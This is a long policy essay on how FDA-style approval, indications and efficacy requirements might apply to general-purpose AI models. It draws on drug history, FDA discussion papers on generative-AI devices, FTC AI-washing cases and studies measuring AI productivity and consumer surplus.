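Drug regulators already have to deal with off-label use, because the FDA controls what companies sell and what they claim about it, but not how doctors practise. Thalidomide reached myeloma patients this way. The FDA first approved it in 1998 for a painful skin complication of leprosy. A year later, Singhal and colleagues reported that about a third of 84 patients with advanced myeloma had responded to it, and doctors prescribed it for myeloma for seven years before the FDA approved that use.

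Off-label prescribing is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a national survey of American office-based doctors to estimate that 21% of the use of 160 drugs in 2001 was off-label. Nearly three-quarters of the off-label use had little or no scientific support.

Eguale and colleagues (2016) compared the harms of off-label and approved prescriptions in Quebec, where an electronic record system required doctors to enter the reason for each prescription. Among about 46,000 patients, there were 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment for off-label uses and 12.5 for approved uses. But off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones, and the extra harm was concentrated among off-label uses without strong evidence. Patients who receive drugs off-label may be sicker in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the study suggests that the evidence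 for a use protects patients, whether or not the use appears on the label.

When a drug is used off-label, the doctor is supposed to judge the evidence for that use. The doctor has examined the patient, can stop the treatment, and may be sued or lose their licence for a reckless choice. A pharmacist checks the dose and the patient's other medicines, and an insurer may refuse to pay. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the regulator was not rigorous enough.

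Some medicines and medical devices are sold without a prescription. To sell a device over the counter, a company must show that consumers can use it safely and effectively by themselves, according to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). An over-the-counter product also has a short list of uses printed on the box.

A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, so in effect every use of it is off-label, and people use it without a prescriber. At an FDA meeting in 2025, a researcher cited a study which found that nearly a quarter of people who use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) have used one for their mental health, MedTech Dive reported. The nearest thing to a prescriber is the developer's usage policy. At the time of that meeting, OpenAI's policy prohibited using its products for medical advice, Law360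 reported. Two months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which helps people understand their test results.

### How the FDA decides which AI products to review

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers this intended use from what the company says, how it designed the product and how it distributes it, according to the agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Developers of general-purpose models don't usually intend them as medical devices, so the models fall outside the FDA's review. But a company that builds one into a product for diagnosing patients has made a device and is responsible for it.

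Software for hospital paperwork or a healthy lifestyle is also generally not a medical device. Some low-risk software, such as health reminders for people with chronic diseases, may count as a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for it.

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, blurs these boundaries because its output can go beyond the product's intended function. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug, which it would normally not regulate. If the app used a language model, it might also recommend a different combination, which would be directing treatment. A tool that summarises a doctor's appointment could likewise add a diagnosis the doctor never made.

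A test based on intention also gives companies a reason to claim little for their products, because the FDA can't demand a trial of a product it doesn't regulate. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), by a student fellow and a law student, argues that this disclaimer doesn't settle the matter, because the FDA may also consider the product's design and how customers actually use it. Reason magazine (2025) takes the opposite view of chatbots made for mental health, arguing that costly device rules would harm people looking for help.

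In November 2025 the agency gave its outside advisers a test case that shows what happens as an indication widens. In it, a company sells a therapist chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The company then wants to sell the chatbot over the counter to people with the same diagnosis, which removes the prescriber. Next it wants the chatbot to make the diagnosis itself, so no professional has confirmed that users resemble the people in the trial. Finally it wants to cover several conditions related to sadness, for users who may have none of them. By then no single endpoint or comparator fits every user, even though the product is still much narrower than an ordinary chatbot.

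The FDA set out its current thinking in August 2026 in a discussion paper, which is less formal than draft guidance. According to the extracts in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", and would test the finished product instead of the model alone. The FDA would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For example, advice on a cream for poison ivy would rank low on harm, and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the output would not lower the rating.

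Even a medical chatbot with a stated use can receive more kinds of question than anyone could test. The FDA has proposed examining it somewhat like a doctor, who qualifies without having faced every possible case. The company would first run standard tests of the chatbot's knowledge, its judgement about when to send someone to hospital, and its consistency across different patients. A chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would fail. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running the chatbot alongside normal care with its answers hidden, or by testing it with actors playing patients.

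The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, which could mean a long wait or no care at all. The choice of comparator could decide the outcome, because a mediocre chatbot may do worse than a psychiatrist but better than six months on a waiting list. The FDA can't know which comparison applies until it knows who will use the chatbot.

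The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefit and risk before launch if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. The company might repeat the original tests on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device specialist at a law firm, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this for devices, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do it. A pilot scheme, TEMPO, now goes further by letting some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participating company provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone using an AI voice.

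Monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if harms show up in the data soon enough for someone to act. Bad advice about insulin would probably show up in a sample of conversations, and the company could then correct the model. But an epidemic started with a model's help might not show up in anyone's data until it was too late to stop.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, containing conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy, describes a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation. The product's fixed rules govern the treatment, which may be why the agency doesn't count it as a device enabled by generative AI.

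### Approving each application

The FDA in effect approves finished products with a stated use, not the underlying model. A regulator could do the same outside medicine, for software that screens job applicants or drafts contracts. The stated use would restore the familiar parts of weighing benefit against risk. For example, a tool that reads chest X-rays has a population, an endpoint (cancers found) and a comparator (radiologists working without it).

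AI Now's memo argues that FDA methods carry over most directly to AI applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does its job. The memo's experts doubted that anyone could list the possible harms of the underlying base model in advance, and they suggested borrowing from the way financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system. They still wanted developers to document base models, because an application's reviewers would need that information. The memo notes that the group did not always agree.

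The FDA has suggested a version of that documentation. A model's developer could file confidential details with the agency, and any company building a device on the model could refer to them. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules so that drug companies can use them without learning the recipe. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that the filing would not authorise the model for any use.

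The main objection is that catastrophic misuse arises at the level of the model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the general chatbot, or a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, rather than a product that a regulator has approved for reading X-rays. As Carpenter and Ezell observed, thieves could also steal a model before its release, when there is no application to review.

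Reviewing applications one at a time also leaves out the largest risk. Suppose 1,000 applications run on one model, and the model has a one in 100,000 chance of helping to start an epidemic that kills a million people, for an expected toll of ten deaths. Refusing any single application leaves the model available through the other 999, so the marginal risk of each is close to zero. A regulator could correctly approve all 1,000 without anyone checking whether their combined benefits justify the model's existence. The regulator could instead count a share of the ten deaths against each application, but someone would first have to assess the model.

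Application review also misses much of the benefit. A large part of what people do with a general chatbot, such as working out a tax form or practising Spanish, falls outside any application that a company would submit. Those uses would disappear if only approved applications were legal, but if the general chatbot stayed on sale without review, companies could avoid the regulator by telling customers to use it instead.

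### Approving by class of user

A regulator could instead approve a model for certain people. Prescription drugs are a partial precedent, since doctors can obtain drugs that the public can't. The FDA's discussion paper includes the same idea, that an answer may be riskier when given to a patient than to a professional who can spot a mistake. Developers have also restricted access themselves. Anthropic, for example, limited its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview to chosen users.

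Limiting the model to approved users restores a defined population and, to some extent, a comparator. If those users are security engineers at hospitals and banks, a regulator can compare how many software flaws they find with the model and with their current tools. The risk to outsiders also falls if the users have passed checks and have something to lose.

A user's job doesn't determine how they will use the model, though. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed almost any test of professional standing. Accounts can also be shared or stolen. Meanwhile, each excluded group loses all of the model's benefits. That loss may be small if the model's main advantage over existing ones is in finding security flaws. It would be large if the model is better at everything. The regulator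 would then have to decide which professions deserve access, and students and small businesses would probably come last.

### Approving by form of access

A developer can keep a model on its own computers and let customers send it questions, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others can run and alter their own copies. A regulator could approve the same model for the first kind of release and refuse it for the second.

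A regulator can mostly weigh how much control the developer keeps over the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that models running on users' own hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. They also list what users gain from running a copy themselves, including privacy for sensitive data, freedom to adapt the model and a version that doesn't change without warning. A hospital might value all three. The regulator can therefore compare these two forms of access to the same model and ask whether the extra benefits of publishing the weights justify a release that nobody can reverse.

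Solaiman and colleagues also show why "open" and "closed" are crude categories by distinguishing whether a model is available from whether people can use it in practice. In early 2025, the weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 were free to download, but the hardware to run it at home cost at least $256,000. A closed model with a simple chat window was much easier for people with no technical skill to use, including people with bad intentions. The hardware barrier was easy to avoid, though, since other companies rented out access to open models, and small models trained to imitate a stronger one could run on a personal computer.

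Approving a product based on how people access it can limit how harm spreads and help ensure that someone can stop it, but it doesn't define what the product is for. A regulator who approves a hosted chatbot knows that the developer can switch it off, yet still has no endpoint for judging whether the chatbot does any good.

### Approving by dangerous capability

The remaining option is to start from the harm. The regulator lists a few abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into power stations without human help, and tests each new model for them. A model can go on sale only if it has none of these abilities or comes with safeguards that work.

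This answers the objection to approving applications, because the regulator can test the model itself before release. The regulator can also use a comparator when measuring risk. Testers can give one group of volunteers the new model and another group existing models and a search engine, then measure how much further the first group gets on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The difference is an estimate of marginal risk.

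A list of dangerous capabilities is close to the reverse of an indication. The FDA names the uses it has assessed and found worthwhile, and makes no finding about the rest. A regulator that instead lists the uses it considers dangerous allows everything else without asking whether it is useful. This approach would miss ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice to millions of people, and any catastrophe that nobody had thought to list.

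This procedure also leaves out the benefits, even when they come from the ability that the regulator is testing. A model that finds flaws in software helps the engineers who repair them as well as the criminals who exploit them. A model skilled in virology may help to design a vaccine. If the regulator refuses every model above a set level of ability, it imposes a risk ceiling that no benefit can justify exceeding. If it allows exceptions for valuable models, it needs to measure their value, which tests for danger can't do.

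A regulator could combine these options, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities and applications for usefulness. But a drug's indication lets a regulator weigh benefit and harm in one decision, for the same people and the same use. Under the combined scheme, the officials who test models would see nearly all of the catastrophic risk and those who review applications would see nearly all of the benefit, so someone would still have to weigh the two against each other.

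## Would an efficacy requirement make sense for an AI model?

The US rule that a drug must work grew out of hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. He was concerned about patents and high prices, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The hearings raised wider concerns about how companies sold drugs and how the government regulated them, but Congress passed a bill only in response to thalidomide.

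In September 1960, an American company, William S. Merrell, had applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because there was too little clinical evidence, despite intense pressure from the firm. Merrell meanwhile gave the drug to nearly 20,000 Americans without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to it in the United States. Thalidomide was a strange argument for an efficacy requirement, because it worked as a sedative but wasn't safe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the existing law.

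Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October 1962, without Senator Kefauver's price controls. Makers now had to prove that new drugs worked, and the FDA had to approve each new drug before it could go on sale. Until then, an application had taken effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

The new rule also applied to drugs already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market, according to the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Thirty panels of six experts examined the companies' evidence for about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 claimed uses, and found only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

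The Court said that 70% of the individual claims lacked substantial evidence, while FDA historians say that 40% fell short of "effective". The panels used grades between effective and ineffective, which may explain part of the difference. After further trials, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved in those years were ineffective.

Removing them took decades. The agency had finished 98% of the work by 1984, but FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from April 2022 and a few cases still open, including one on amphetamines. Drugs in open cases may stay on sale.

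### Why proof of safety was not enough

Three separate reasons support the efficacy requirement for drugs: patients and doctors often can't tell whether a drug works, a useless drug can take the place of a useful one, and a drug with no benefit isn't worth any risk.

The 1973 case shows why Congress didn't leave the question to doctors. Hynson sold a drug called Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. To show that it worked, the company sent reviewers a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. But many threatened miscarriages don't end in miscarriage, so a doctor who prescribed a sugar pill would also see many pregnancies continue. FDA's regulation *Adequate and well-controlled studies* defines the purpose of trials as separating a drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.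 The Supreme Court gave Hynson a hearing on its evidence but upheld the standard. Justice Douglas wrote that Congress had come to see doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held", as treacherous.

Even before 1962, the FDA worried that useless drugs would displace useful ones. When a company claimed that its drug treated a deadly disease for which an effective treatment already existed, the agency sometimes demanded proof that the new drug worked, because it considered a worthless substitute unsafe. In the Laetrile case, Marshall listed some of the supposed cancer cures that Americans had bought since 1900, including turpentine liniment, coloured floodlamps and a paste of glycerine and Limburger cheese. He added that doctors often can't tell that a cancer patient is terminal except in retrospect. Someone who abandons standard treatment as hopeless may therefore lose a chance of remission.

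Nearly every drug has side effects, so a drug with no benefit isn't worth taking, even if those effects are mild.

The efficacy requirement is also narrower than it sounds. In Marshall's account, a drug is effective if it does what its maker claims, such as prolonging life or reducing pain. The maker doesn't have to prove that the drug is better than existing ones, although the FDA considers those when it weighs benefit against risk. The maker also can't avoid the test by claiming nothing, because the FDA approves a drug only for a stated use.

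### When can users see that an AI model works?

A programmer who asks a model for code can run the code. If it fails, the programmer knows within seconds and can try another model. Some faults, such as security holes, stay hidden, and it takes a trial to find out whether the tool saved time. But the programmer still has much better evidence of whether the product works than a patient taking Lutrexin.

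Medical advice is more like Lutrexin. Most people with a cough recover whatever they do, so good and bad advice usually appear to work equally well. A patient who does badly can't know whether different advice would have helped.

Hiring scores are even harder to judge. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and 700 of them would do the work well. An employer who uses a score no better than random numbers will hire about 70 good workers and 30 bad ones, and may conclude that the tool is right 70% of the time. The employer never learns that about 630 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well. The applicants can't judge the score either, and may not know that it exists.

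So the case for requiring someone other than the user to test the product depends on the use, and one general-purpose model can serve all three uses.

The danger that an ineffective model will keep people from using something better depends on how easily they can switch. Someone who finds a chatbot useless for practising Spanish can try another the same evening, but a person with chest pain who gets false reassurance may lose the hours in which treatment would have worked. An organisation that signs a long contract for a bad product can't spend that money on a better one.

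The argument that no risk is worth taking without a benefit applies most clearly to frontier models, because their worst possible harms are so large. But a pass-or-fail efficacy test would do little about those harms, because nearly every frontier model would pass. The review of older drugs found a third of them ineffective, whereas it would be hard to find a frontier model that is useless to everyone. The model discussed earlier has a small chance of helping to start an epidemic, which amounts to ten expected deaths. Its developer could prove that it writes good business letters, and the regulator would still not know whether its benefits were worth ten deaths.

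### The case for a requirement

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the fullest case for testing efficacy. It argues that AI policy has focused on risk and largely neglected whether the products work. Regulators have to judge whether benefits outweigh harms, but the institute thinks they lack clear evidence of specific benefits. The institute wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses and what good it does, using measures beyond profit and growth.

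The institute expects an efficacy requirement to produce knowledge as well as approval decisions. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. It also points out that AI systems often affect people other than their users. Employers, banks and police forces use AI on applicants, borrowers and suspects, who can't switch to another system if it doesn't work.

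Much of this builds on *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which argued that debates about AI ethics skipped the question of whether the AI worked at all. It drew on 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. Some systems were built for an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed in real-world use, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. One example was Michigan's automated fraud detector, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits.

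Raji and colleagues also noted that audits of hiring tools rarely checked whether the scores predicted job performance. Auditors looked for bias instead. A tool that gave every applicant a random score would probably pass such an audit, because it would treat all groups alike.

Their evidence predates ChatGPT, and most of it concerns software built for one narrow task. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, but it is still hard to predict what they will do reliably. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied the same classification of failures to general-purpose AI. It concluded that definite statements about functionality were hard to make because representative tests were difficult to design, and that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

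More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Users can give an agent a "skill", an add-on set of instructions for a particular kind of work. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) classified 125 confirmed failures that skills had caused. In 86 of them, the problem was how the skill carried out the task, and in another 24 the agent put its output in the wrong place. Only two happened because the skill's description made it look suitable for a task it didn't fit, so reading the descriptions carefully would have prevented very few of the failures. The study did not measure how often skills fail, so it is better evidence for testing products before relying on them than for any view of how bad they are.

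An efficacy test for AI is at least possible when the product has a stated use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, notes that the FDA had already approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. This precedent is less demanding than it appears because the FDA clears most devices on the basis that they are similar enough to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

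### The case against

A regulator may have no claim to test for a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute concedes that the makers of such models are much less likely than drug companies to make specific claims. The law could require a claim, as drug law does, but the makers would choose an easy one, such as "helps users draft text", which is true of every popular chatbot.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for technological stagnation. The institute accepts that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition between drug companies. A large AI developer could afford efficacy trials for every new model more easily than a small developer could. Either would probably have replaced the model before the results came in.

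Efficacy trials may be unnecessary for AI models because the market already shows which ones are useful. A subscriber who gets nothing from a chatbot can cancel, and a company can try two models on its own work before paying for either. Sam Peltzman's argument against the 1962 drug rules assumed that buyers can judge what they buy, which is more plausible for chatbots than for drugs.

Popularity is weak evidence when buyers can't see the result, though. The drug company Upjohn defended Panalba, a widely prescribed combination of antibiotics, partly by citing its success with doctors. In *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970), available on Justia, a federal appeals court held that commercial success and acceptance by the profession were not by themselves substantial evidence. Businesses have made mistakes when buying AI, too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive selling in the United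 States, has brought a series of cases over "AI-washing", meaning false or unsupported claims about AI. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), seven of the eight most recent cases involved claims made to businesses. Many of those customers were small firms, and a bank with its own engineers might have done better.

Even a perfect market would show only what a model is worth to the people who pay for it. It would not account for harm to people outside the sale, such as the victims of an epidemic or a cyberattack that the model helped cause.

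The most important objection to an efficacy requirement for frontier models is that they can be dangerous because they work. Raji and colleagues dismissed fears of AI that works too well, which was reasonable for much of the software they examined in 2022. But Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to chosen users because of how capable it was. A drug's effect counts in its favour, since the patient wants it, whereas a model's skill at virology is both a benefit and a danger. Aviation authorities can certify that an aircraft is safe without assessing its benefits, but a regulator can't separate a model's danger from its usefulness as easily.

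A general rule requiring proof that every model works would therefore catch few of the models that worry people most. A government could instead adopt any of four narrower requirements.

### Proof of advertised claims

The FTC already enforces a limited version of an efficacy requirement for AI products. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's April 2025 complaint, which alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. Customers would struggle to notice the errors because they use the tool on text whose origin they don't know. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time.

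The FTC started Operation AI Comply, its campaign against such claims, with five actions in September 2024, according to Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* DLA Piper counted 13 cases by May 2026, including some in which the AI barely mattered or didn't exist.

| Seller | Claim | FTC's allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBA Machine | AI software would earn buyers a substantial income from online shops | Buyers lost more than $15 million | Ban on selling business opportunities; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
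| Air AI | Buyers were likely to earn large sums and could get refunds | Earnings claims were false or unsupported, and refund promises misleading | Similar ban; $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000 |
| CMG Media and two partners | An AI tool aimed advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices | The firms had no such tool and resold email lists at a markup | $930,000 in total |

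The details of the FBA Machine case come from *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). CFO Dive reported the Air AI payment. The FTC (2026) finalized the CMG orders in August.

This requirement mainly helps buyers who can't judge a product for themselves. It also limits how much misleadingly marketed products displace legitimate ones. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* reports that Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI providers to reach consumers. The requirement doesn't stop people from taking a risk for no benefit, because a company can describe a dangerous product accurately.

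The FTC has moved away from policing what AI products might be used for. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews. The Commission decided that the tool wasn't illegal just because customers could misuse it. DiResta describes the agency as pursuing false claims about AI while avoiding restrictions on the technology itself.

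Rules against deceptive claims may cover general-purpose models. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC said that a wrong answer isn't necessarily deceptive, but that a company may deceive customers by misstating how likely its system is to be wrong. A regulator could test a claimed error rate. But a developer that publishes no error rate would have less to prove, whereas a drug maker must show that its drug works before selling it.

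The FTC also acts after the sale and bears the burden of proof. According to DLA Piper, if CMG and its partners had not settled, the FTC would have needed to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court to recover any money. US drug law began in much the same way. AI Now Institute notes that the 1906 law let the government regulate claims on labels, and that Congress later gave the FDA power over the products themselves because regulating label claims had not protected the public. In 1962 Congress also moved the regulation of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA.

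### Proof of benefit before the government buys

A government can demand evidence as a customer without passing a law that binds every seller. A department that wants software to detect benefit fraud could require a trial on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. The department knows the task, the people affected and the comparator (its current staff or software), none of which is fixed for a general-purpose model.

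Evolv, another company in the FTC's campaign, sold AI weapon scanners to schools. In 2024 the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they detected weapons, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. If a school district had asked before signing how often the scanners missed knives and how often they stopped pupils over laptops, it could have compared them with ordinary metal detectors.

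Requiring evidence of efficacy for AI systems that governments buy protects against displacement better than the other options, because public money spent on a useless system can't be spent on something that works. It also protects people who can't judge or refuse the system used on them, such as benefit claimants. Governments buy enough software that their standards might spread to private customers.

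An efficacy test for government purchases would do little about catastrophic risk. If a ministry decides that a frontier model isn't worth buying, the developer can still sell it to everyone else. The test would also be based on the ministry's own needs, so a model that summarises documents well could pass even if it also had dangerous capabilities.

### Proof that a dangerous ability has a good use

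A regulator could instead ask for evidence of benefit only where a model has a dangerous ability. If a new model is unusually good at virology, for example, its developer would have to show that the skill helps vaccine researchers or doctors. The developer of a model that is good at breaking into computers would have to show that it helps people who defend computers.

Under this approach, the part of the model that creates a risk would itself have to provide some benefit, because no risk is worth taking without one. The ability to write good business letters would no longer count as a reason to release a model that is also skilled at working with pathogens. Tests of dangerous capabilities, which otherwise measure only harm, would also have to measure benefits.

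The standard of proof would have to be high, because almost every dangerous skill has some respectable use. The choice of endpoint would matter as much as it does for a drug. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws in hospital software, and engineers repair 90 of them before criminals with the same model can exploit them. The developer could report 90 repairs, but a criminal may need only one of the other ten flaws, and the hospital may have been safer when nobody knew about any of them. The number of flaws found or repaired is a surrogate endpoint for the outcome that matters to the hospital, which is fewer successful attacks.

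Showing that a model has a good use for some people doesn't show that everyone should have it. If 5,000 virologists account for nearly all of the benefit, the evidence supports giving the model to them. It might be worth having only under restricted release, like thalidomide for myeloma.

### Proof that a less dangerous model could not do the job

The most demanding requirement would compare a new model with safer ones. Let B₁ and R₁ be the benefit and risk of the new model, and B₀ and R₀ those of a less dangerous model that people can already use. An efficacy requirement like the one for drugs is met if B₁ is greater than zero, but this one is met only if B₁ is greater than B₀. Otherwise, the extra risk, R₁ − R₀, brings no extra benefit.

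The requirement extends the argument against taking a risk for nothing. It is stricter than US drug law, which does not require a maker to prove that its drug beats the alternatives. It also guards against a more dangerous product replacing an adequate, safer one because it is newer.

The answer would vary from job to job. The older model might handle 960 of 1,000 routine letters properly and the new one 965, while the new model might succeed three times as often at designing candidate drugs. A developer could justify offering the new model to drug designers and keeping the older one for letters. Developers already sell models of different strengths side by side, so this wouldn't require a new kind of product.

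A developer would have a reason to test the older model carelessly. Drug companies have faced a similar complaint, that their trials gave the comparator drug at too low a dose. The regulator could reduce the problem by letting an independent team, or the older model's own developer, prepare the older model for the test. Refusing to approve the new model would also achieve little if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

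Passing an efficacy requirement would still not settle whether the new model should go on sale, because the extra benefit, B₁ − B₀, could be positive but far too small to justify the extra risk, R₁ − R₀. A regulator can estimate a drug's extra benefit from one trial in one disease, but for a general-purpose model it would need results from a great many tasks and a way to combine them.

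## Can the benefits of a general-purpose model be measured?

A regulator reviewing a new model would want to know how much benefit it adds over the models people already have. Economists and AI researchers have four main ways of measuring what AI is worth, but they have mostly used them to make other comparisons.

| Method | What it measures | What researchers usually compare AI with |
|---|---|---|
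| Trials of people at work | Time taken or work completed | The same work without AI |
| Compensation surveys | How much users would want for giving AI up | A month without any AI tools |
| Benchmarks built from real jobs | Quality of the finished work | Work by human experts |
| National accounts | Output and productivity | An economy without the AI boom |

### Trials of people at work

The best-known study of AI at work, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, concerns customer support. It followed 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management. The employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The study was therefore a natural experiment rather than a randomised trial. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour,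 *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the most skilled gained little.

Whether a general-purpose model shows a benefit depends on the outcome measured, just as a drug trial's result depends on its endpoint. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents.

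*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Since even experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a model helps or slows them, a regulator can't rely on users' estimates alone to measure its benefit.

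METR, the research organisation behind the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

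The second trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) puts little trust in the result because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR thinks the trial probably understated the benefit, since the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI was likely to help most.

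Drug investigators face the same problem when patients won't accept a placebo, and they can test the new drug against the standard treatment instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that made the equivalent comparison for AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is the comparison a regulator needs, but the pilot covered only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

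Speed gains can also overstate benefits. Workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speed gain of 3x, but a gain in the value of their work of only 1.4x to 2x. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the developers who had misjudged their own speed.

Some of the gain to individual workers is also lost before it reaches the firm. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues took longer and sent more of the code back for changes.

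### How much users would want for giving AI up

Trials of work tasks can't measure what a chatbot is worth to someone planning a holiday or trying to understand a letter from the bank. Economists measure this value as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. It can be large when the product is free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of surplus from generative AI in 2024, while four leading companies took in about $7 billion from it in the United States, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

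The method is simple. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value. In March 2026 that came to $124.50 a month. The yearly total is then

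$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion

The median was only about $11, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that much or less. Most of the total comes from a minority who value it highly. The total could be too low, because 12% of people turned down even $500 and the researchers capped each person's value at that amount. It could also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money they would actually take.

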